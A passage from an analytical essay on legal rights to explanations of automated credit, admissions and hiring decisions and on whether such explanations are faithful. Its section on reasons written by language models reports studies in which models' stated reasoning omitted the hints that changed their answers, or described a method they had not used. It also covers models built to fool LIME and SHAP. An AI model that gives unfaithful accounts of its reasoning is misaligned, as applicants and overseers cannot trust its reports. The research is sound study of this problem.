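The courts differ more over when a person is entitled to an explanation. A consumer seldom knows how the bank or shop that refused her made its decision. The Bayreuth court therefore presumes that a company which pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes similar reasoning by the Regional Court in Bamberg, which based its conclusion on the commercial use of the score and on letters from banks. Other German judges have found no automated decision in the cases before them, and so no right to an explanation of the logic.

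Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a stricter view in a decision of 11 June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company that could automatically refuse customers who wanted to pay by invoice or in instalments had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The man later asked the credit agency to explain the logic. The agency objected that he had to point to a real decision, and that it wasn't enough for the score to have contributed "somehow, somewhere, at some time perhaps" to one. The court agreed and set aside a ruling in the man's favour, because the lower court had not established whether anyone had made a concrete decision about him or what effect it had.

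The ruling limits the Austrian right to explanations of scores behind particular decisions. Someone who discovers that her score is poor can't use the right to find out why before she applies for a flat or a loan. This fits the CJEU's emphasis on contesting decisions, but it doesn't help people plan, which Vredenburgh considered just as important.

A second ruling on the same day concerned a man who wanted to see the statistics that a credit agency had linked to his age and place of residence to score him. He argued that they were his personal data. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026), the court accepted that the finished score was personal data but held that general economic statistics didn't become personal data merely because the agency had used them to calculate the score. It expressly left open whether the agency had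 to disclose them as part of the logic.

The bursary student would have the same problem. The school she attended is clearly information about her, but the university could argue that the school's completion rate of 0.4 is a statistic about other people. She needs that figure to check her score. If she can't get it as her own data, she has to get it as part of the explanation, so the content of the explanation matters more.

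Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which takes effect in November 2026, makes the transparency duties for scoring more concrete. The consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes it as the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring.

### A possible change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The article would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. A controller could rely on the needs of a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal would make automated refusals easier to defend, but it wouldn't add a right to explanation to the article.

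Until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text, Article 22 stands as it is. The CJEU found the right to an explanation in Article 15, so a new Article 22 would affect that right mainly by changing which decisions it covers.

### The United Kingdom after February 2026

British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them, because the CJEU delivered it after the UK left the EU. They also have new provisions to interpret, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

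The UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover significant decisions that a controller takes without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts these decisions when they are based on especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. For other data, controllers no longer have to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent. They can make the decision if they have a lawful basis for using the data and provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

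One of these safeguards is to provide the person with "information about decisions" of this kind that the controller has taken about her. The phrase refers to decisions already made about a particular person, which suggests outcome explanation. But it doesn't specify how much information the controller must give. A university could claim to have fulfilled the duty by telling the student that a computer refused her on 3 May. Her best reply would be that Article 22C also requires the university to let her contest the decision, and that she can't do so without knowing the grounds.

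In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO took a view closer to hers and asked controllers for information specific to the decision. The draft shows how the regulator intends to apply the law, but a court could still accept less. Ministers could also settle the question through regulations, since Article 22D lets them add to the safeguards or spell them out.

The student could still rely on Article 15 of the UK GDPR. If British judges follow the CJEU, she can get an explanation of both the mechanism and her result under that article. If they prefer the reading that Wachter and colleagues defended in 2017, she can get the general logic under Article 15 and some information about her own case under Article 22C.

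### The EU's AI Act and its rules on consumer credit

The GDPR's right to explanation covers only decisions in which no human plays a real part. If an admissions officer reads a computer's ranking and then makes up her own mind, the right doesn't apply, but it does if the ranking effectively decides the matter. Two newer EU laws apply even when a human plays a real part in the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's third annex. These include systems that decide on admission to education, sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role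 of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

The second of these phrases describes an outcome explanation. The first refers to how much the system contributed to the decision, which neither an outcome explanation nor a mechanism explanation necessarily includes. If an admissions officer rejected a candidate because of a low computed score, the university would have to say so, but it would apparently not have to explain how the system calculated the score. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may know little about how the system works if it bought it from someone else.

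Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In Dun & Bradstreet, the court held that the GDPR provides a right to explanation for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 probably matters most where a human took part in the decision.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed the Chapter III rules for the high-risk uses in the annex to December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is also in Chapter III. A university could therefore argue that it isn't yet using any system to which the right could apply. A rejected candidate could reply that Article 86 refers directly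 to the list in the annex. The wording supports the candidate more, though it would be strange if the EU had meant people to have a remedy sixteen months before most of the duties it accompanies.

For loans, Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 is more explicit than the GDPR or the AI Act. Member states have had to apply it through national law since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. That includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment", which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can then give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

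A single sentence of the directive thus requires an explanation of both the result and the mechanism. The requirement applies even if a loan officer signed the refusal, so the borrower doesn't have to prove that the decision was automated. The word "explanation" leaves room for the legal justification that Górski wants, since an assessment of creditworthiness is a judgement about a person and not just a calculation. But the directive doesn't expressly require the lender to show that its criteria are fair.

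### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the "specific reasons" for the refusal, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. A lender can't merely write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. These rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

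Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system may select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and naming the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The lender may instead compare her with applicants who only just passed. If the bursary were a loan and the university compared the student with the average applicant, it would give her grade average and her school's completion rate as the principal reasons.

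This is a feature attribution without the numbers. The commentary doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so under this rule the student wouldn't learn the pass mark or how much better her grades would have had to be. But an American lender has to name every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The student would therefore find out about the school, which a university could leave out by sending only the counterfactual about grades.

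The notice works less well when the model is complex, because the commentary's two methods suit a scorecard that adds up points, and a black-box model may have no fixed number of points for each factor. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form when the real reason is something else, such as what the applicant bought and where.

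The Bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Act and Regulation B remained in force, so a lender that invents its reasons still breaks the law. But lenders lost a clear statement that complexity is no defence. The CJEU had made the same point for the EU three months earlier.

These rules cover credit. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and loans. It would have required organisations to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how far the system had contributed, and what kinds of data it had used and from where. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires organisations to describe the unfavourable decision in plain language and explain the automated system's part in it. This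 is closer to Article 86 of the AI Act than to a credit notice, because people learn the system's role but not necessarily how it works.

### Result, mechanism or both

The table sets out what each of these laws requires, though several of the requirements depend on how courts interpret a short phrase. French administrative law is one of the few that leave less to interpretation. It requires public bodies to disclose the weights as applied to the person.

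| Law | What the person can obtain | Status in December 2026 | Result, mechanism or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, as the CJEU reads it | In force | Both, but not necessarily the full algorithm |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force, with a rewrite under negotiation | Neither expressly |
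| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about decisions taken about her | In force since 5 February 2026 | Result, in unspecified detail |
| UK GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic | In force | Mechanism, and also the result if British courts follow the CJEU |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Arguably since 2 August 2026, otherwise from December 2027 | Result, plus the system's role |
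| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation of the credit assessment, including its logic and risks | Applies since 20 November 2026 through national laws | Both |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | In force, with the guidance on algorithms withdrawn | Result |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A plain description of the decision and of the system's part in it | From January 2027 | Result, plus the system's role |

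## Whether an explanation of the result is true to the system

The CJEU's judgment requires a controller to explain the procedure it "actually applied" to a person's data. CK could not check whether Dun & Bradstreet's account of its calculation was true. Computer scientists call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the system computed. Anyone who thinks outcome explanations are enough has to show that people can rely on them even if nobody checks the mechanism.

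An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true, because the controller chooses which of several true statements to send. The standard methods of explanation also produce conflicting explanations, and a developer with something to hide can design a system to look harmless under these methods.

### Choosing among true statements

The university in the bursary example could truthfully blame either the student's grades or her school. Real models allow many more such explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, studied a German dataset that describes loan applicants by 20 features. With a common type of black-box model, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant.

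Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals. But a lender that sends only one may choose one that causes it no trouble. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) and compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in many ways and reports only the analysis that gave a significant result. They think the demand for advice people can act on makes the problem worse, because it gives a lender a respectable reason to leave out an applicant's age or sex.

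As a remedy, they propose that explanations should be designed to give understanding before advice, and that controllers should commit to a method before seeing its results, as scientists do when they preregister a study. A lender that had registered its method couldn't switch to another after a complaint, but it could still have tried ten methods on old applications and registered the one that never mentions gender.

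Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example. Bob's model turns down Alice's loan application, and he tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and is accepted. Bob never told her that the model would also have accepted her first application if she had been a man. He had said that he preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, and by that standard he should have given her the explanation about gender.

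On their definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if another one available to the controller ranks higher by the controller's own criterion. The weak point is the criterion. They describe a woman of 30 with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job, whose lender has five counterfactuals to choose from. These are the two that matter:

- She would have got the loan as a man with an income of €28,000.
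- She would have got it as a woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

If the lender prefers the fewest changes, the statement about gender wins by two changes to three. But the lender could instead measure distance, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1 across her data and the five options. A change of gender or job type then counts as 1, €1,000 of income as 0.1 and a year of age as 0.2. The distances are:

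- for the statement about gender, √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.044
- for the statement about her job, √(1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Under the second criterion, the statement about her job ranks first. Both criteria are standard in the field, so a lender that looks at the possible explanations before it announces a criterion can hide the role of gender and still appear to follow its own rule.

### Whether an auditor would notice

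Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an outside auditor could catch a controller doing this. They trained a model on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, and generated counterfactuals with the program DiCE. The version they used replaces the value of one feature with a value from another person's record, then tries two features, and so on until the result changes. Their imaginary controller withheld any counterfactual that involved sex, marital status or family relationship.

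The first auditor had the model, the code and the stated criterion. When the controller claimed to send the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could rerun the procedure for ten people and find that the controller had sometimes sent a worse one. When the controller claimed to send the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong for the same ten people and had to check 100 to find 8 for whom a better explanation existed. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten people at random would find no such person a little over 40 per cent of the time.

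The auditor is worse off if the controller doesn't disclose the seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between a run that could change any feature and a manipulated run that avoided the sensitive ones, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 of them, the manipulated run changed fewer features on average. An auditor who preferred shorter explanations could have mistaken it for the better run.

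Applicants who have only their letters could pool them, but this would seldom help. It might help if the lender claims to use a simple model. Suppose a bank says that it adds up points for income and gender, but its letters tell women that they must earn more than €50,000 to be approved and men that they must earn less than €50,000. Adding points could not produce both results, so the letters would prove that the bank's description was wrong.

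An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better counterfactual, but can rule it out only by checking every alternative. Even a perfect rerun shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the letter, not how many other procedures the controller tried first. These experiments relied mainly on one dataset and one family of programs, so the figures may not apply elsewhere, but proving that nothing was left out would be difficult with any data.

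### How LIME and SHAP calculate attributions

A controller could try to avoid the problem by listing how much each input counted. The two best-known methods for this, LIME and SHAP, run the model on altered versions of a person's record.

LIME builds a simple imitation of the model around one person:

1. It makes many copies of her record with slightly different values.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
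3. It fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the results, and gives most importance to the copies closest to her.
4. It reports the weights of the simple model as the attribution.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The inputs are the team and the model's output is the winnings. The calculation starts from a comparison record, such as the average applicant's, and puts in the person's own values one at a time. The effect of a value can depend on which others are already in, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

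attribution of an input = average over all orders of (output after adding it − output before adding it)

The attributions add up to the gap between her output and the comparison. For the original bursary formula the order makes no difference, and SHAP gives the −5, −1 and −4 in the earlier table. Running all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of 7 inputs is easy, but 20 inputs have more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

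Suppose the university replaced its formula with a cruder rule. Every applicant gets 64 points but loses 12 if her grade average is below 6.5 and her school's completion rate is below 0.41. The student, with an average of 6.0 and a completion rate of 0.4, gets 52 points and fails.

SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant and divides the 12-point loss equally between her grades and her school. If her grades are entered first, her score doesn't change until her school is entered, when it falls by 12 points. In the other order, it falls by 12 when her grades are entered. SHAP averages the two orders, so grades and school each get −6.

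LIME might vary her grades by up to 0.3 and the completion rate by up to 0.03. None of the altered grades reaches 6.5, but some of the altered rates reach 0.41, so LIME attributes the result to the school alone. Neither explanation is wrong. SHAP measured how she differs from the average applicant, and LIME measured what would matter if her record were slightly different. A university that wanted to avoid discussing schools would have a reason to use SHAP.

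### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how common such conflicts are. They applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on four datasets: COMPAS records, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The simplest of their measures is

feature agreement = number of inputs on both methods' top lists ÷ length of the list

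Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. Rank agreement is stricter and counts an input only if both methods put it in the same position. The COMPAS comparison used the top 5 of 7 inputs, so any two lists had to share at least 3, and feature agreement couldn't fall below 0.6. The order of the inputs is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom one method tended to rank high the inputs that the other ranked low.

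The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, whose records had 20 inputs, and most about the news articles, where every word was an input. For the articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP, which worked with whole regions of a picture, ranked those regions similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while the rankings from two methods that worked with single pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

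Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had encountered such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate survey, 14 people said they ran into disagreements in their own work. Half settled these with a personal rule, such as using their favourite method, and 5 described no way of settling them.

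When people in this survey chose between two conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one fitted their intuition better. Intuition is a poor way to find out whether a system is behaving strangely, because a data scientist who doesn't expect a model to use race may reject the explanation that shows it does.

Similar problems arise in explaining predictions about students. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict who would pass each of five online courses that a Swiss university ran between 2013 and 2015. The models used records of how students watched videos and answered quizzes. The researchers chose 100 students from each course and explained the prediction for each student with LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and CEM, which looks for facts whose absence keeps a prediction the same.

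In one course on signal processing, the methods' top-five lists included 13 different features in total. LIME gave weight only to what students did in the second half of the course, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. When the researchers plotted the explanations from all five courses, the explanations grouped by method rather than by course, even though the courses covered subjects as different as microcontrollers and African cities. A student's explanation therefore depended more on the method used than on the course she took.

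Swamy and colleagues also tried to find out which method was right. The signal processing teacher had given them a map of which weeks built on which, and they expected a good explanation of a student's week 5 result to point to work in the weeks before it. LIME, SHAP and CEM all did this to some extent. For week 9, which built on weeks 5 and 6, LIME missed the connection. But the map describes how the subject fits together, and the model may have learned to predict results some other way, so an explanation that ignored the map could still have been faithful to the model.

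In her 2025 thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy reports that expert educators asked to judge explanations saw practical value in them but disagreed about which ones to trust. She concludes that researchers should move away from methods that approximate a black box and build interpretable models.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more about it, and letting the developer adjust how much they agree. This would spare a bank from choosing between two lists, but agreement alone wouldn't make the shared list correct, since two methods can miss the same thing.

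Bordt and colleagues argue that in a complicated model there is generally no unique fact about how much each input contributed, and so no single true reason for a decision. They think there may therefore be no fact that could make the list correct. In the cruder bursary rule, for example, the 12 points depend on grades and school together, so any division of the points between them is a convention. But the argument doesn't make every explanation arbitrary. The student would have passed with a grade average of 6.5, and a letter that denied this would be false.

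### Explanations that conceal what a model does

A developer can also set out to deceive. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate against real people while both methods produce explanations that look unbiased. Both methods rely on altered records, many of which describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and a model can behave differently on those records than on real applicants.

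Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. According to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), a developer can train a model that looks fair to an auditor who reads its counterfactuals, even though it gives some groups a much easier route to acceptance. Researchers have proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), which attempts to protect LIME and SHAP. But Hinns and colleagues reviewed earlier work on explanations that make a model look fairer than it is, and they report that no detection method can completely rule out such explanations.

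Bordt and colleagues argue that a controller doesn't need such tricks, because its ordinary technical choices give it enough freedom. On a diabetes dataset, they trained two standard models that agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each. When they changed only the group of people SHAP compared a person with, almost all the credit moved from one feature to another. On breast cancer data, they could hardly tell the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy from those of a model trained on random labels.

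Whether this freedom does harm depends on who is explaining what to whom. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to find its mistakes, so it will look for the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan expects the customer to use the explanation against it. In daily life we learn to trust people whose explanations have repeatedly proved right, and they have a reason to be honest because they want to keep our trust. Someone who gets one letter about one loan has no such history with the bank.

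The same organisation can have a reason to mislead in one case and not in another. A university that predicts which students will struggle, and wants to help them, gains nothing from a misleading explanation. It has more reason to mislead when it refuses someone a bursary. The threat of a fine could make it more careful, but only if somebody can detect a misleading explanation.

### Reasons written by a language model

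An employer can now ask a language model to assess an application and state its reasons in the same reply. These reasons may read much better than a list of numbers, but the model generates them as text, just as it generates the verdict, and they do not necessarily describe what led to it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than reasoning that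 mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was true to the system.

Planted hints may exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used pairs of ordinary questions, asking models whether one thing was larger than another and then whether the second was larger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and argued for each answer. This pattern appeared in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The method detects unstated reasons only when they lead to a contradiction, so it would miss a model that answered both questions consistently for a reason it never mentioned.

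In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's account of a calculation with the calculation itself. They traced which internal features were active while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path approximated the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens), which is correct but is not the method it had used.

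That comparison is the most direct evidence of the three, because it doesn't infer the cause from the answers, but it is hard to do on a large scale. Lindsey and colleagues said their technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two numbers is far simpler than judging an application. Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, so an applicant can't use the percentages to estimate how likely it is that a current model's reasons are incomplete.

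An employer could adapt the hint test without looking inside the model. It could run the model several times with and without the name of the applicant's school in her application and see whether the decision changes. If the decision changes but the written reasons omit the school, the reasons are incomplete.

### Readable models, standard methods and outside checks

Rudin's answer to these problems is to use an interpretable model, from which the student could work out any counterfactual that the university left out. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested them where the two sides' interests conflict. Swamy's thesis describes an interpretable model that gives short explanations without losing accuracy, which suggests that interpretability need not reduce accuracy in education. Many banks have long used simple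 scorecards, but Hinns and colleagues point out that this is a custom, not a legal requirement.

Controllers that keep a black box could lose the choice of explanation method. According to Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, even a single method can yield several explanations, so prescribing LIME or SHAP would not be enough. Hinns and colleagues want each sector to agree on the whole procedure, including the types of model, the program, the criterion for choosing a counterfactual and the rules for random seeds. American credit law already does some of this in its commentary on scorecards, but it still lets lenders choose between two comparison groups.

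A common procedure would stop a lender from trying several methods and keeping the one that gives the most flattering explanation. However, it would give developers a fixed target, and it might be easier to design a model that looks fair under the official method than one that looks fair under all of them. The body that sets the standard would also have to decide which question people most need answered. A rule that favours the fewest changes would have exposed Bob, but another applicant might learn more from a different rule.

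The third reply is to let a regulator or court check the explanation. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets already allows an authority to see what the applicant can't. Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the controller's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing results for men and women. But that leaves the applicant with a letter that nobody has checked. The examiner could also rerun the applicant's record, first changing the facts in the letter and then changing others, to see whether the letter left out something important. The examiner would need access to the model for this but wouldn't need to understand its weights.

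Krishna, Swamy, Bordt, Hinns and their colleagues all generated explanations for research, so their studies show how explanations can go wrong but not how often controllers mislead people in practice. To find that out, a regulator could take a random sample of letters from lenders and universities and rerun each case on the version of the model that decided it. It would count the letters whose counterfactuals don't change the result, and those that omit a smaller change, or one involving a sensitive fact, that would have changed it. It could also plant a known rule in a test model and see which explanation methods reveal it.

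If such a survey found few misleading letters among controllers that had not expected an inspection, people could reasonably rely on explanations of the result without seeing the algorithm. If only the controllers that expected an inspection sent few misleading letters, the inspections would have to continue.

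## Whether an explanation lets people challenge a wrong decision

Even if an inspector has checked the university's letter and found it accurate, the refused student still has to work out from it whether the university made a mistake about her. Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions as well as improve their chances next time. To test this, Huang and Grote went through the ways a decision can be wrong and asked whether a counterfactual would expose each one.

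Three purposes that an explanation might serve are justification, recourse and contestability. Justification concerns the use of a model for everyone, and the other two concern one person's result. Someone who wants recourse accepts a refusal and asks how to succeed next time, while someone who contests it thinks it was wrong and wants the organisation to reverse it.

They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes asking for a review, a correction or a rerun. The information needn't be an explanation. If a lender tells an applicant how uncertain its model's prediction about her was, it hasn't explained the decision, but it has given her a reason to ask for a review. For simplicity, they consider only fully automated decisions. If an official had the final say, the applicant would also have to find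 out how the official weighed the model's recommendation.

Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to warrant a review. It meets the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision. If a student's school certificate shows a higher grade than the university's record, the certificate meets the triggering standard. To meet the overturn standard, she must also show that the higher grade would have brought her score to 60. Huang and Grote ask only whether explanations can meet the triggering standard.

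### Discrimination

In one of their examples, an employer's model rejects a man called Kenji. He would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. If the employer's program looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, he will learn that experience mattered but not that race did.

Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the statement about race even if it doesn't describe the smallest change and race wasn't the main reason for his rejection. On their view, a counterfactual supports a complaint if the law or relevant rules forbid using the changed feature, and if the result depends on that feature firmly enough to justify a review.

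The same counterfactual can rarely both give someone advice and support a complaint of discrimination. Advice has to concern things people can change, while complaints of discrimination mostly concern things they can't, such as race, sex and age. A program set up to find useful advice will therefore never find the statement Kenji needs.

Nor is it enough to test each suspect feature separately. Suppose a black woman falls 6 points short, and the model gives 4 points for being white and 4 for being a man. She would still have failed as a white woman or as a black man, but she would have passed as a white man. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to check the combinations too. If there are n suspect features with two possible values each, the number of counterfactuals to check is

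2ⁿ − 1

because each feature can either change or stay the same, and the case in which nothing changes doesn't count. Three features give 7 counterfactuals, ten give 1,023, and thirty give more than a billion. The number grows faster still when features have more than two values. A computer could easily run 1,023 checks, so for a short list of features the harder task is deciding which ones belong on it.

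A mechanism explanation would work better here if the model were readable, because the woman could see both sets of 4 points in the formula without testing any combinations. The model might instead use postcodes rather than race, and postcodes can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. She would see the postcodes in the formula, but she would need data on other applicants to show their effect.

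Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to prove a case. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, would also have had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that the illness didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score and letter might have had none.

The bursary student is in a similar position if she receives the letter about her school's completion rate. The letter proves that the rate affected her result, but not that the university did anything wrong. If the university's own regulations promised to judge applicants only on their individual records, the letter would be enough to trigger a review. Otherwise, she might try to show that the rate disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnic group, but she couldn't do that from the letter or the formula.

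She could also argue that no applicant should lose points for their school's record, which in Huang and Grote's terms is a dispute about justification. If she won, the university would have to rescore everyone, whereas a successful challenge to her own rejection would change only her result.

### A pattern that does not fit the person

A model can be fair and accurate and still be wrong about someone unusual. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The hospital tells him that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. This reasoning makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and tiredness. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron.

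If the model is right about 95 per cent of patients, Yaojun has to show that he is probably among the other 5 per cent. He has a good start, because he knows from the counterfactual that the prediction depended on his diet, but he has to supply the rest himself, including the connection between diet, iron and fatigue. He was also lucky that the letter was about his diet, since the hospital might have sent an equally true statement about his sleep. To know which statement would help him, the hospital would have had to know where its model goes wrong, and then it could have fixed the model.

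A list of everything the model considers would help him in a different way, because he could see that thalassaemia wasn't on it. Mechanism explanations have this advantage because a counterfactual can mention only features the model uses. However, he would still need medical knowledge to see why the omission mattered.

The student might have a complaint of this kind too. Suppose many pupils from her school had dropped out of a local college that has since closed. Her school's rate of 0.4 would be correct but a poor guide to her own chances at a different university. She would think of this argument only if she knew that the decision had used the rate.

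### Mistakes in the record or the calculation

Huang and Grote's remaining cases concern ordinary mistakes. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it calculates that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. A clerk may have typed a figure wrongly, the figures may be out of date, or the bank may have used the wrong formula. If the bank tells her that it would have accepted a lower ratio, she can work out the ratio herself and see that it is already low enough. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her about something else, such as the size of her deposit. These mistakes are more or less random, so no rule for choosing a counterfactual will reliably pick the entry that is wrong.

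They therefore recommend that the bank simply ask applicants to confirm their records, and rerun the application if anything is wrong. This would catch the typing error and the outdated figures. It might not catch the wrong formula, because Aisha's recorded debts and income could be correct. To find the wrong formula, she would need an explanation of how the bank calculates the ratio, and anyone who noticed the fault could tell all the other applicants.

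The bursary example shows how an accurate letter can hide a mistake. The grade letter would have exposed the clerk's original error at once. Now suppose instead that the clerk made two smaller mistakes:

| | On record | True value | Points on record | Correct points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 6.0 | 7.0 | 30 | 35 |
| Attendance (%) | 80 | 90 | 16 | 18 |
| School's completion rate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
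| Score | | | 54 | 61 |

She should have received the bursary. Correcting only the grade would give her 59 points, and correcting only the attendance 56, so the refusal depended on both mistakes. When she reads that she needed an average of 7.2, she will compare it with her real average of 7.0 and conclude that she narrowly missed. As before, the formula would help her only if she knew her school's rate. If she saw the record, she would spot both mistakes, and her certificates would be enough to trigger a review. The university could then rerun the calculation and reverse the decision.

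### Why a strange explanation proves little

A higher standard of evidence leads to a harsher verdict. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would oblige an organisation to reverse a decision if it took its own aims seriously. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. For any applicant, they distinguish three decisions:

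- The bank would make the ideal decision if it knew the future. It would lend if y = 1, where y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not.
- The best decision on the true data is to lend if P(y = 1 | x) > τ. Here x is her true data, P(y = 1 | x) is the real chance that someone with this data repays, and τ (tau) is the chance of repayment that the bank requires.
- In its actual decision, the bank lends if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on record and p̂(x̃) is the model's estimate from it.

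She has grounds for a challenge if the actual decision differs from either of the others. She doesn't have to argue that τ is too strict, because the bank chose it.

They then looked for cases in which an explanation would seem absurd to people. In a set of German credit records, they found an applicant whom their model refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have accepted if she had asked for 1,382. Nobody expects to improve her chances by asking for more money, and two almost identical applications should surely get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

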